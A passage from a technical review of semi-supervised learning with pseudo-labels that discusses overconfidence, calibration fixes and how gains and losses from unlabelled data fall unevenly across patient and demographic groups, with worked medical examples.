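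Training on its own predictions can make even a perfectly calibrated model overconfident. For example, a model might give each of 100 unlabelled scans that it can't tell apart a 96% probability of being healthy, and 96 of them are. If it trained on their true labels, a prediction of 96% would minimise the average loss. But all 100 scans get the pseudo-label "healthy", including the four from ill patients, so the loss is lowest at 100%. Similar labelled scans would pull the prediction back towards 96%, but a small labelled set may include none from ill patients.

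Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) explain this more formally in *Do not trust what you trust*. They divide the accepted images by whether the model favours the same class for both copies. When the classes differ, the pseudo-label can correct the prediction for the heavily altered copy. When they match, the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's highest probability, a measure of uncertainty called the min-entropy, and reducing it makes the model more certain of whatever it already predicts. After the early part of training, the classes matched for more than 80% of the accepted images.

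Some older methods also reduce uncertainty, but they use the Shannon entropy, which has little effect on nearly undecided predictions. With two classes and a prediction of 55%, the min-entropy's slope is about nine times as steep as the Shannon entropy's. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues argue that this steeper slope reinforces early mistakes before the model has learned enough to correct them. The filter limits the problem because an image counts only if the model is already confident about its lightly altered copy, but the prediction for the heavily altered copy can still be close to 50%.

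Their experiments fit this account. They compared FixMatch and two successors with adjustable thresholds, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, against a model trained only on the labeled examples. All three were more accurate than that model but worse calibrated. The researchers also examined the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For images from one class of STL-10, another photograph collection, the highest logits for wrong classes rose from about 7.5 with labeled examples alone to nearly 12.5 with FreeMatch.

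Worse calibration doesn't always make probabilities less useful overall. Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The Brier score, which reflects discrimination as well as calibration, improved from 0.214 with labels alone to 0.074 with FixMatch, because FixMatch was much more accurate.

### What gets through the filter

Suppose a hospital has 100 expert labels and adds 600 pseudo-labels, which are predictions its model made with at least 95% confidence. If the model is calibrated, at most about 5% of the pseudo-labels, or 30, are wrong. If only 80% are correct, 120 are wrong, and the model is training on more wrong labels than expert labels.

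The 120 wrong pseudo-labels don't necessarily outweigh the true labels. FixMatch averages the loss separately over labelled and unlabelled images, so if the hospital has 700 unlabelled scans, each true label has a weight of 1/100 and each pseudo-label has a weight of 1/700. The wrong pseudo-labels then have a total weight of 0.17, compared with 1 for the true labels. But a model's mistakes are often concentrated in one kind of case. If all 120 are for scans of an unusual form of the disease, and only five of the expert labels are for that form, the wrong labels for these patients have more than three times the weight of the expert ones (0.17 against 0.05).

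Simpler methods without separate averages have a bigger problem. Arazo and colleagues point out that when 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are labelled, an ordinary batch of 100 images contains one true label on average. They recommend putting a minimum number of labelled images in every batch, as FixMatch does.

Sohn and colleagues measured how many wrong pseudo-labels got through at the end of training, using CIFAR-10 with 250 labels.

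| Confidence threshold | Unlabelled images accepted | Wrong pseudo-labels among those accepted | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.4% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.05% |

With a higher threshold, the model accepts fewer images but makes fewer mistakes, and 0.95 gave the lowest error rate. Even on this easy task, the model was overconfident. At a threshold of 0.99, a calibrated model would get at most 1% of the accepted images wrong, but this one got 2.1% wrong. Sohn and colleagues suggested that better calibration would be a promising addition to FixMatch.

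Many more mistakes get through on harder tasks. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, less than 65% of predictions with over 90% confidence were correct for both FixMatch and FlexMatch. Even late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled images were being used with a wrong pseudo-label.

Confirmation bias also gets worse with fewer labels. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found this by checking how many of FlexMatch's pseudo-labels were correct at the end of training. Adding pseudo-labels from another source helped most at the start of training, when the model's own are least accurate. Results also depend more on chance when there are fewer labels. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labels, changing only the random numbers used in training, and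 the error rate ranged from 5% to 13%.

The choice of images to label can matter even more. With one label for each of the ten classes, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the labelled images were the most typical of their class, but only 10%, no better than guessing, when they were the least typical.

Adding unlabelled data can therefore make a model less accurate. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) tested difficult versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 50 randomly chosen labels. When the classes looked alike, FixMatch was 38.1% accurate, compared with 48.6% for a model trained only on the labelled images. When every class included some rare kinds of example, FixMatch was more accurate than the labels-only model, at 79.2% compared with 59.3%. A hospital with 50 labels would struggle to tell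 in advance which situation it was in.

### Averaging over a Bayesian last layer

In 2022, Loh and colleagues made one of the first attempts to improve calibration during semi-supervised training. The last layer of a neural network normally has one fixed value for each weight, the numbers that determine its output. Loh and colleagues replaced these values with probability distributions, which makes the layer approximately Bayesian. To make a prediction, the model draws several sets of weights and averages the results. If three draws give a class 99%, 90% and 60%, the model's confidence is 83%, whereas an ordinary network might have given 99%.

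They also changed the filter to accept the images on which the draws agree most, instead of requiring 95% confidence. On CIFAR-100, after a short initial period, it accepts the top 75% of each batch, however uncertain the model is about those images.

The method that improved the most was UDA, which is similar to FixMatch but trains on probabilities instead of treating the pseudo-label as certain. The last column below is the accuracy plus the ECE, and this sum equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

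| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, UDA | 44.0% | 0.491 | 93% |
| 400 labels, UDA with Bayesian layer | 59.7% | 0.310 | 91% |
| 10,000 labels, UDA | 77.3% | 0.153 | 93% |
| 10,000 labels, UDA with Bayesian layer | 78.3% | 0.136 | 92% |

An ECE of 0.310 is still severe overconfidence, though much better than 0.491. The improved model was about 91% confident on average but right only 60% of the time. About 0.157 of the 0.181 drop in ECE came from higher accuracy, and the rest came from slightly lower confidence. In all four rows, the models were a little over 90% confident on average, though their accuracy ranged from 44% to 78%.

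It is therefore hard to know whether better calibration made the model more accurate or the reverse. Loh and colleagues followed the models during training and found that the ordinary versions improved at first, then grew more confident while more of their accepted pseudo-labels were wrong. With the Bayesian layer, the share of correct pseudo-labels kept rising. We would expect this if confirmation bias had been holding the ordinary models back, but it doesn't show which part of the new method helped.

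The new method also made UDA's pseudo-labels less extreme. UDA sharpens its probabilities before training on them. With two classes, its usual setting turns 70% into 89%, while the setting used with the Bayesian layer turns 70% into only 72%. FixMatch treats pseudo-labels as certain, so it has no such setting. With 400 labels, the Bayesian layer raised FixMatch's accuracy only from 56.4% to 59.0% and cut its ECE from 0.366 to 0.331. The milder sharpening may therefore explain much of UDA's gain, although FixMatch also had less room to improve.

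The hardest tests used versions of the collections in which some classes were much rarer than others, as many diseases are. In the version of CIFAR-100 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as its rarest, FixMatch was 28.6% accurate with an ECE of 0.55, and UDA with the Bayesian layer was 31.9% accurate with an ECE of 0.50. The second model was wrong about two-thirds of the time, but its average confidence was around 80%.

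### Limiting, mixing and softening

Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues limit confidence directly by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the highest logit exceeds another by more than a fixed margin. With two classes, a margin of 3 would correspond to a confidence of 95%. The penalty applies only when the model favours the same class in both copies, because that is where they found the problem.

The penalty needs no extra labels and requires no assumption about how the labelled set was drawn, but it limits right and wrong predictions alike. It still helped somewhat when the labelled set was unrepresentative. In one test, the most common classes in the labelled set were the rarest in the unlabelled set, and the penalty lowered the ECE of all three methods, in one case from 0.086 to 0.072.

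Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. A blend of 60% cat photograph and 40% dog photograph gets the label "60% cat, 40% dog", so the model learns to give less extreme probabilities. Arazo and colleagues used mixup to cut the error rate of simple pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10 from 11.4% to 7.2% with 4,000 labels. With 500 labels, the error rate was still 32%, and they lowered it by also putting more labelled images in each batch.

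Mixing two images with wrong pseudo-labels can spread the mistakes. Rahman and colleagues designed CalibrateMix to avoid this by always pairing a labelled image with an unlabelled one. They also pair easy images with hard ones, judging difficulty by how far the score for an image's label exceeded the next-highest score during training. They chose their labelled images at random, with the same number from each class, whereas a hospital's labels come from patients whom doctors chose to test.

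*CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025) uses labelled images to measure overconfidence during training. It sets some aside as a validation set, which the model doesn't train on directly. After each pass through the training data, it calculates the validation accuracy in each confidence bin, as for the ECE. If predictions with about 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, a labelled training image with that confidence gets a softer label, with 80% for its true class and the other 20% spread over the remaining classes. CaliMatch also learns a temperature, a number that divides all the logits. With two classes, a temperature of 1.5 turns a confidence of 95% into 88%.

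CaliMatch is meant for unlabelled data that include classes absent from the labelled set, such as a disease for which the hospital has no labelled scans. A second, separately calibrated part tries to detect and exclude images from these classes. But CaliMatch's corrections are right only if the validation images are typical of the unlabelled images from the known classes. A validation set from a specialist clinic would give the wrong corrections for patients elsewhere.

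The table shows each method's results on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Added to | Labels | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues | FixMatch | 200 | 0.278 | 0.216 |
| Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues | FixMatch | 400 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| Rahman and colleagues | FixMatch | 400 | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| Rahman and colleagues | FixMatch | 2,500 | 0.212 | 0.127 |
| Bae and colleagues | OpenMatch | Validation set also needed | 0.256 | 0.025 |

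CaliMatch has the most impressive result, but it was tested under different conditions. In its test, 60% of the unlabelled images came from unseen classes, and a model trained only on the labelled images was already 60% accurate. On TinyImageNet, a harder image collection, CaliMatch reduced the ECE only from 0.413 to 0.233. OpenMatch is a relative of FixMatch that also tries to reject images from unseen classes.

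CalibrateMix worked well with 25 labels per class but made almost no difference with four, where overconfidence was worst. With four labels per class, Rahman and colleagues cut the ECE of a newer method, SoftMatch, from 0.264 to 0.163 by adding CalibrateMix and label smoothing, which softens every label by a fixed amount. On the easier CIFAR-10, the same additions raised SoftMatch's ECE from 0.030 to 0.048, so a fixed amount of softening doesn't suit every task.

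The baselines differ even more than the improvements. With 400 labels, FixMatch had an ECE of about 0.36 in two of these studies but only 0.135 in the one by Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues. They started from a network pretrained on a large image collection, while the others trained theirs from scratch. The pretrained network also made far fewer errors. Pretraining probably improved calibration more than the remedies did with 400 labels.

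The same study used pretrained networks to compare its penalty with the Bayesian layer. With 200 labels, the Bayesian layer lowered FixMatch's ECE from 0.278 to 0.250, less than the penalty did. With 400 labels, it raised the ECE from 0.135 to 0.168. A remedy that works for one kind of network may therefore not work for another.

### Subtracting the push towards confidence

Schmutz and colleagues change the loss so that a model gains nothing by simply becoming more confident about everything. Their version is

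$$\frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{L}} L(x_i,y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n_u}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{U}} H(x_i) - \frac{\lambda}{n_l}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{L}} H(x_i)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the *n*ₗ labelled images, and the second is the pseudo-label loss on the *n*ᵤ unlabelled ones. *H* is the whole pseudo-label loss for an image, not just the cross-entropy formula. The third term, which is new, subtracts the same pseudo-label loss computed on the labelled images without their true labels.

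Suppose the model raises its confidence from 80% to 99% for every image. With λ set to 1, the second term falls by about 0.21, but so does the amount subtracted in the third term, so the two changes cancel. Any net change comes from the first term, which depends on whether the predictions are right.

The terms cancel on average if the labels are missing completely at random. Under that assumption, Schmutz and colleagues prove that their method keeps the main theoretical guarantees of training on the labelled data alone, including one for calibration. If the labelled patients are sicker than the rest, or had tests because a doctor was worried, the model's confidence may differ between labelled and unlabelled patients, in which case the terms no longer cancel.

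They tested the method on DermaMNIST, a set of small skin lesion images in which one type of lesion is much more common than the others. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each type) with 1,000 labels.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26.9% | ±2.3 |
| Pseudo-labels | 22.0% | ±1.5 |
| Debiased pseudo-labels | 28.8% | ±1.0 |

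Ordinary pseudo-labelling made the model worse because too many of the pseudo-labels were for the common type. The debiased version undid the damage, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it did better than training on the labelled data alone. In five small collections of medical images, ordinary pseudo-labelling always gave a worse cross-entropy on test images than training on the labelled data alone.

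The gains for FixMatch are less convincing. Schmutz and colleagues had to modify FixMatch before they could apply their correction, and the modification lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 93.9%. The correction brought it back to 95.4%. They also derived a formula for the best value of λ, but couldn't estimate that value well from few labels.

### Checking a threshold before using the labels

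A hospital may also use pseudo-labels in a later analysis, for example to find out how a disease affects blood pressure. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows how to predict the error that a threshold causes in such an analysis.

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 10 points. An analyst uses a calibrated model to label patients above a probability threshold "ill" and the rest "healthy". The model's average probability is 80% in the first group and 30% in the second. Because 80% of the first group and 30% of the second are really ill, their average blood pressure differs by 8 − 3 = 5 points, half the true effect. The factor of 0.5 is the difference between the two average probabilities, so the analyst can calculate it without true labels. Kurbucz derives a more general version that adjusts for other variables, such as age.

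If the factor is far from 1, Kurbucz recommends using the probabilities themselves, unless the labelled patients alone would give a more precise answer. In one simulation, keeping only predictions with at least 95% confidence left 57 of 3,000 people and made the average squared error 456 times as large as with the probabilities. But in a test on US census data with 2,000 labels, the factor was about 0.92, and using the labelled people alone still worked best.

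The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled people come from the same population, and that the probabilities are calibrated even among people with the same values of the other variables. It also covers only one round of pseudo-labelling, so it doesn't account for confirmation bias, which is a serious limit for the models in this section. If an overconfident model gave the same two groups average probabilities of 99% and 1%, the factor would be 0.98 and the threshold would look safe, but the analyst would still find only half of the effect. Kurbucz recommends testing calibration on the labelled set first, which again requires enough labels.

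### The cost of a held-out set

The best-known way to fix overconfidence is to recalibrate the model after training, using a held-out set of labelled cases. Bae and colleagues argue that this is too late for semi-supervised learning. Recalibration can make the final probabilities less extreme, but it can't undo what the model has already learned from wrong pseudo-labels.

Holding out cases to check or correct a model's confidence also leaves fewer labels for training. A hospital that holds out 20 of its 100 labels has a fifth fewer to train on and still can't check the model properly. Suppose the model is at least 95% confident about all 20 held-out cases, but its real accuracy on such cases is 80%. It still has a 21% chance of getting at least 18 right, which would seem consistent with its confidence. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points takes about 250 labels,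 more than the hospital has. Fitting a single temperature takes fewer labels than checking each bin, but one temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about some patients and underconfident about others.

Research papers often avoid this problem by using far more labels than their headline figures. Arazo and colleagues used 5,000 labelled validation images to choose settings for models trained on as few as 500 labels. Schmutz and colleagues warn that much of the reported success of semi-supervised learning depends on large validation sets that wouldn't be available in practice. A hospital with only 500 labels in total can't tune its model this way, so it should expect worse results than the published ones.

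## Which groups gain and which lose from unlabelled data

Semi-supervised learning usually raises a model's average accuracy, but even then the model can get worse for one group of patients. Wrong pseudo-labels are most common in the groups that the model predicted badly before it saw any unlabelled data. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) builds its argument on this pattern.

1. A model trained on a small labelled set is more accurate for some groups than for others.
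2. The pseudo-labels are this model's predictions, so the groups it predicts well get mostly correct ones and the other groups get more wrong ones.
3. Further training pulls the model towards the pseudo-labels, whether they are right or wrong.
4. The groups that the model predicted well therefore improve, while the others improve less or get worse.

Suppose the first model classifies 90% of men's scans and 60% of women's scans correctly, and a hospital has 1,000 unlabelled scans from each group. If every prediction becomes a pseudo-label, 100 of the men's labels and 400 of the women's will be wrong.

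If the model is calibrated for women, a strict confidence filter lets through few wrong pseudo-labels for them, which can weaken the second step. Women would then get fewer pseudo-labels than men but not much worse ones, so they would probably gain less but not be harmed much. The argument is strongest when the model is overconfident about the group it predicts badly. The third step doesn't always follow either, because training on similar images with correct labels can counteract a wrong pseudo-label.

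### An upper limit on a group's error

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical version. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a group's error rate *R* after semi-supervised learning satisfies

$$R \;\le\; \bar\eta \;+\; P(\tilde Y \neq \tilde Y^*) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

The first term is the expected share of wrong labels in the group's combined data, which equals the first model's error rate multiplied by the share of examples that are unlabelled. Zhu and colleagues consider this term the main source of differences between groups.

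The second term is the chance that a class drawn at random from a pseudo-label's probabilities isn't the most likely one, so sharper pseudo-labels make it smaller. A pseudo-label of "70% healthy, 30% ill" contributes 0.3. FixMatch treats its pseudo-labels as certain, which makes this term zero. That lowers the limit on errors, but it also encourages overconfidence, which the theorem doesn't account for.

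Unlabelled data helps because the third term gets smaller as *N*, the group's total number of examples, grows. For a model trained only on labelled examples, the same term uses the much smaller number of labels, but there is no added error from wrong pseudo-labels.

Suppose men and women each have 100 labelled scans and 9,900 unlabelled ones, the pseudo-labels are fully sharp, and every scan has one clear true answer. With δ at 5%, the limits are as follows.

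| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First model's error rate | 10% | 28% |
| Upper limit with labelled scans only | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Upper limit with unlabelled scans added | 12.9% | 30.7% |

Having more scans lowers the limit by 26.6 points for both men and women. Wrong pseudo-labels raise it by 9.9 points for men and 27.7 for women, so overall it falls for men and rises slightly for women.

This doesn't prove that women lose, because an upper limit only rules out error rates above it. The women's error rate could fall from 28% to 20% while their limit rises. The theorem also covers only two rounds of training, in which one model labels everything and a second model learns from the result, whereas FixMatch and similar methods make new pseudo-labels throughout training. Zhu and colleagues see two rounds as a possible worst case because later pseudo-labels may be better, but confirmation bias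 can also make them worse.

The proof also assumes that all *N* examples count as independent evidence, even though each pseudo-label comes from a prediction for an altered copy of the same image. Zhu and colleagues accept that the effective number lies between the number of labelled examples and *N*. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a model chosen before seeing the data. A neural network is fitted to the data, so a complete proof would need an extra term for the network's flexibility. Zhu and colleagues mention a standard way to extend their analysis but don't work through it.

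*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) reaches a compatible conclusion by splitting the gap between groups into bias, variance and noise, as Chen and colleagues did. Unlabelled data leave the bias part unchanged, shrink the variance part and add to the noise part, because some of the pseudo-labels are wrong. In the earlier example of an 8-point gap between men and women, unlabelled data could reduce the 5 points that came from variance. The whole gap shrinks only if the wrong pseudo-labels add fewer points than this reduction removes.

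### The benefit ratio

To measure who gains, Zhu and colleagues define the benefit ratio, the share of the possible accuracy gain that a group actually receives:

$$\text{Benefit ratio} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here *a* is the group's accuracy. The baseline model trains only on the labelled set, the semi-supervised model adds the unlabelled data, and the ideal model trains on the same data with true labels for all of it. If a group's accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and true labels would have brought it to 90%, the benefit ratio is 15/30, or 0.5. If another group's accuracy falls from 40% to 38% when true labels would have brought it to 70%, the ratio is −2/30, or about −0.07.

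Zhu and colleagues propose that a fair method should give every group the same benefit ratio. Equal ratios wouldn't necessarily close a gap between groups. If the second group had risen from 40% to 55%, its ratio would also be 0.5, but it would still be 20 points behind.

The gap between two groups can shrink even when the better-off group has the higher ratio, so "the rich get richer", in this sense, doesn't always mean that inequality grows. Suppose 90% is attainable for both groups, and one rises from 88% to 89.6% while the other rises from 50% to 70%. The first group's ratio is 0.8 and the second's is 0.5, but the gap between them falls from 38 points to about 20.

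Calculating the ratio also requires true labels for the "unlabelled" data, which researchers have for a benchmark but a hospital usually lacks. Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the attainable accuracy from other knowledge. As long as this estimate is above the baseline, it affects only the size of the ratio, not its sign. If the hospital guessed 80% instead of 90% for the first group, the ratio would be 0.75 instead of 0.5.

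### Image classes

Zhu and colleagues first treated each class of CIFAR-10 as a group, with 25 to 50 labels per class. They used UDA and MixMatch, which makes each pseudo-label by averaging predictions for several altered copies of an image. Classes with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, while some others had ratios close to zero. The pattern was similar for two text datasets. Each class had the same number of labels, so the differences weren't due to some classes having fewer.

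The benefit ratio is calculated from the baseline accuracy, so chance errors in the baseline could create a false trend. If a group's measured baseline is too low, its benefit ratio comes out too high, as long as the true ratio is below 1. Such errors would make badly predicted groups seem to gain more, which is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found.

Classes lost accuracy more often when labels were few and unevenly divided among them. With 20 labels for each of five classes and 10 for each of the others, MixMatch lowered accuracy on two classes and UDA on four. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some badly predicted classes do gain, as the dog class did from MixMatch when every class had 25 labels.

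More labels made the benefit more even across classes. Zhu and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-100 to recognise 20 broad categories, then measured the results for each of the 100 finer classes. As the number of labels per fine class rose from 5 to 40, the average benefit ratio rose from 49% to 66%, and its standard deviation across classes fell from 33 to 17 percentage points.

### Toxic comments

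The experiments closest to a real fairness problem used Jigsaw Toxicity, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. Zhu and colleagues grouped the comments by whether they were toxic and by the race they mentioned, not the race of the writer. The table gives the benefit ratios as percentages.

| Group of comments | 400 labels, unbalanced | 400 labels, labelled set balanced | 400 labels, both sets balanced | 800 labels, both sets balanced |
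|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Asian | 25 | 28 | 29 | 13 |
| Toxic, Black | 22 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Toxic, Latino | 28 | 25 | 11 | 8 |
| Toxic, White | −10 | 34 | 41 | 24 |
| Non-toxic, Asian | 27 | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| Non-toxic, Black | −8 | −11 | 14 | 11 |
| Non-toxic, Latino | −14 | −10 | 7 | 17 |
| Non-toxic, White | 29 | 4 | −7 | 20 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 19.3 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 7.6 |

With unbalanced data, three of the eight ratios were negative. Balancing the labelled set, by giving each group equal weight in training, reduced that number to two. Balancing the unlabelled set as well reduced it to one, and adding more labels reduced it to zero.

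The number of labels in the last column is uncertain. The main text gives 800, but an appendix lists the same average and standard deviation for 1,200 labels and gives a standard deviation of 11.7 points for 800. More labels helped either way.

The largest group in the unbalanced data, toxic comments that mention White people, was one of the three that lost, so a group's size doesn't decide whether it gains. The signs in the first column suggest that part of the change may have been a shift in which comments the model flags, which would mean more false alarms for people writing harmless comments about Black or Latino people. The model got better at recognising toxic comments that mention these groups and worse at recognising harmless ones, which happens when a model labels more of these comments as toxic overall. The reverse happened for comments that mention White people. Reading the signs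 this way assumes that true labels would have improved accuracy for every group.

These results are also noisy. Only 282 toxic comments mentioned Latino people, and a tenth of the data went into the test set, so about 28 of those comments would have been available for testing. In the balanced data, each group had about 142 test comments, and for the smaller groups many of these were presumably repeats. A drop of two percentage points would be about three comments.

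A more basic problem with balancing the unlabelled set is that the groups depend on whether a comment is toxic, so balancing them requires the missing labels. Zhu and colleagues call this setting "not practical" and use it to show the best result reweighting could achieve.

### Larger tests and medical images

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested pseudo-labels on a larger collection of comments, including about 1.6 million unlabelled ones. Accuracy for the worst-off group was 66.6% without pseudo-labels, 66.9% with them, and 69.4% with true labels. Results varied by two or three points between training runs, so pseudo-labels had no clear effect on this group. Overall accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.3% with pseudo-labels, but only to 89.9% with true labels. The benefit ratio for all comments would therefore be 5, but the ratio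 is unstable when so little improvement is possible.

Sagawa and colleagues' test on images of lymph node tissue is more worrying for hospitals. The models had to tell tumour from normal tissue. All the training labels came from three hospitals, and the unlabelled images came from a fourth, where the models were meant to work.

| Training method | Accuracy at the three labelled hospitals | Accuracy at the new hospital |
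|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| Simple pseudo-labels | 91.3% | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| SwAV | 92.3% | 91.4% |

Simple pseudo-labelling slightly helped the hospitals where the model already predicted well but badly hurt the one where it predicted poorly, even though the unlabelled images came from that hospital. Accuracy there fell by about twice the 7 to 8 points it varied between runs.

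Noisy Student also uses pseudo-labels, but it trains each model fully before using it to label data, and it replaces the labels only a few times. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly updating pseudo-labels may be harmful. If so, the two-round training in Zhu and colleagues' theorem may not be the worst case.

SwAV does not use pseudo-labels for the disease, so a model can learn from unlabelled images without copying its own first mistakes. The model first learns general visual features by sorting altered copies of the same unlabelled image into the same cluster, and then trains on the expert labels. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the images themselves. In an exploratory test on skin conditions, *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021) found that self-supervised training made accuracy more even across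 skin types, with much better results for the rarer ones.

Two other studies support the idea that the labelled set matters most. *Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning with Bias Adaptive Classifier* (2022) found that FixMatch's pseudo-labels were heavily biased towards the classes most common in the labelled set. *Analysing the effectiveness of a generative model for semi-supervised medical image segmentation* (2022) skewed the sex balance of its training data. In a set of chest X-rays, skewing the labelled images made the model significantly worse for women, but skewing only the unlabelled ones didn't. The differences were smaller in its other data, so this is limited evidence.

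Unlabelled data can also make predictions fairer. *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks* (2019) combined pseudo-labels with training designed to treat groups more equally, and improved both fairness and accuracy over methods that used only labelled data.

### Balancing the pseudo-labels

Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (*Fairness Without Labels*, 2025) tried to correct a model that classifies faces as male or female. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it correctly classified 97.9% of the men but only 48.6% of the women. They trained it further on unlabelled photographs from FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups. Their method, pseudo-balancing, uses the model's own predictions as training labels but accepts equal numbers of "male" and "female" ones, so that the model's more frequent prediction can't dominate.

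The table shows the results with FixMatch at a confidence threshold of 0.9. The last two rows use a different pool of unlabelled photographs, all of East Asian women.

| Further training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| FairFace with true labels | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| FairFace, ordinary pseudo-labels | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| FairFace, balanced pseudo-labels | 82.4% | 77.3% |
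| East Asian women, ordinary pseudo-labels | 88.0% | 74.6% |
| East Asian women, balanced pseudo-labels | 90.3% | 44.1% |

With FairFace, pseudo-balancing cut the gap between men and women from 49 points to 5, but men lost 16 points while women gained 29. With true labels, women would have done slightly better and men would have lost less than 3 points. FlexMatch with pseudo-balancing reached 89.6% for men and 77.1% for women, a gap of 12.5 points.

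The benefit ratio is a sensible 0.92 for women but misleading for men. True labels would also have lowered accuracy for men, so the ratio divides one loss by another and comes out at about 6. This makes men appear to have gained more than any other group, although they lost 16 points.

Pseudo-balancing made results worse on the photographs of East Asian women. If everyone in the pool is a woman, every "male" pseudo-label is wrong, so requiring equal numbers of male and female labels makes half of the accepted labels wrong. The method doesn't require individual gender labels, but it does require a pool with roughly as many men as women. Dong and colleagues could rely on FairFace for such a pool because its creators had already recorded gender and race.

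Forcing equal numbers of "ill" and "not ill" pseudo-labels would be a mistake for most diseases. If 5% of patients are ill, a set of pseudo-labels that is half "ill" either contains many errors or greatly overrepresents the disease. A hospital would have to match the share of "ill" pseudo-labels to the disease's real prevalence in each group, which it may not know.

Some methods guess group membership instead. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) used a separate model to guess each speaker's gender, then gave the groups different weights in training. This reduced the gap in true positive rates by 29%, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1.5%. For race, the study sorted recordings into clusters without racial labels. Reweighting 16 clusters reduced the gap from 0.183 to 0.147, but reweighting 32 reduced it only to 0.172. The researchers needed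 speakers' recorded race to tell which number of clusters worked better.

Another approach is to limit how much the pseudo-labels count. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) warns that wrong pseudo-labels can make a model effectively ignore the trusted labels from a minority group. It builds on methods that use the labelled examples to correct for errors in the pseudo-labels, and adjusts the weight of the pseudo-labels during training because their quality is unknown in advance. A correction estimated from all the labelled patients together may still be wrong for a small group.

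### Alzheimer's disease and the use of prevalence

Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, used the records of 97,403 older patients at UCLA Health in Los Angeles, 4,250 of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. They classed the rest as unlabelled rather than healthy, because doctors often miss the disease.

The method first labels patients negative if they look very unlike the diagnosed ones. It then labels the undiagnosed patients most likely to have the condition positive, until the share of positives in each racial or ethnic group is close to an outside estimate of the true prevalence. These estimates were 10% for White patients, 18.6% for African American patients, 14% for Latino patients and 7.4% for East Asian patients. After training a final model, Tran and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each group.

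The model found 77% to 81% of the test cases in each group, compared with 39% to 52% for a model with the same kinds of input that treated every undiagnosed patient as healthy. The method requires each patient's race or ethnicity, so the study left out people for whom it wasn't recorded. It also depends on the prevalence estimates. The low estimate for East Asian patients allowed fewer positive pseudo-labels, and the positive labels used in training covered only 67% of their cases, compared with 84% to 92% in the other groups.

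The test was partly circular. Tran and colleagues did not have a specialist's diagnosis for each patient, so they counted people as having Alzheimer's if their records showed related conditions or dementia drugs. Among the cases without a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis, 45% were counted only because of a code for memory loss, which was also the model's second most important input. When the researchers stopped counting that code as evidence, the model identified only 59% to 68% of the remaining cases.

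### Calibration by patient group

A high benefit ratio doesn't show that a model's probabilities are right, because the ratio measures only gains in accuracy. Suppose unlabelled data raise the model's accuracy from 60% to 75% for one group, where 90% is attainable, and from 40% to 55% for another, where 70% is attainable. Both groups get half the attainable gain, so both ratios are 0.5. If the model's average confidence is 76% for the first group and 93% for the second, doctors can trust that confidence much less for the second group.

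No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report the calibration error of a semi-supervised medical model separately for each patient group. Tran and colleagues come closest. Their model had a lower ECE than the comparison models, although it was overconfident at some of the higher predicted risks. They reported these calibration results for all patients together, and compared racial and ethnic groups using a "balanced" Brier score, which adds the average squared error for ill patients to the average for healthy patients.

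The balanced score can reward bad calibration. If 10% of a group is ill and a model gives everyone a 10% risk, it is calibrated, but its score is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model that gives everyone a 50% risk scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which counts as better. The method's scores of 0.17 to 0.25 show that it separated ill from healthy patients well in every group, but not whether a predicted risk of 30% means the same for a Latino patient as for a White one.

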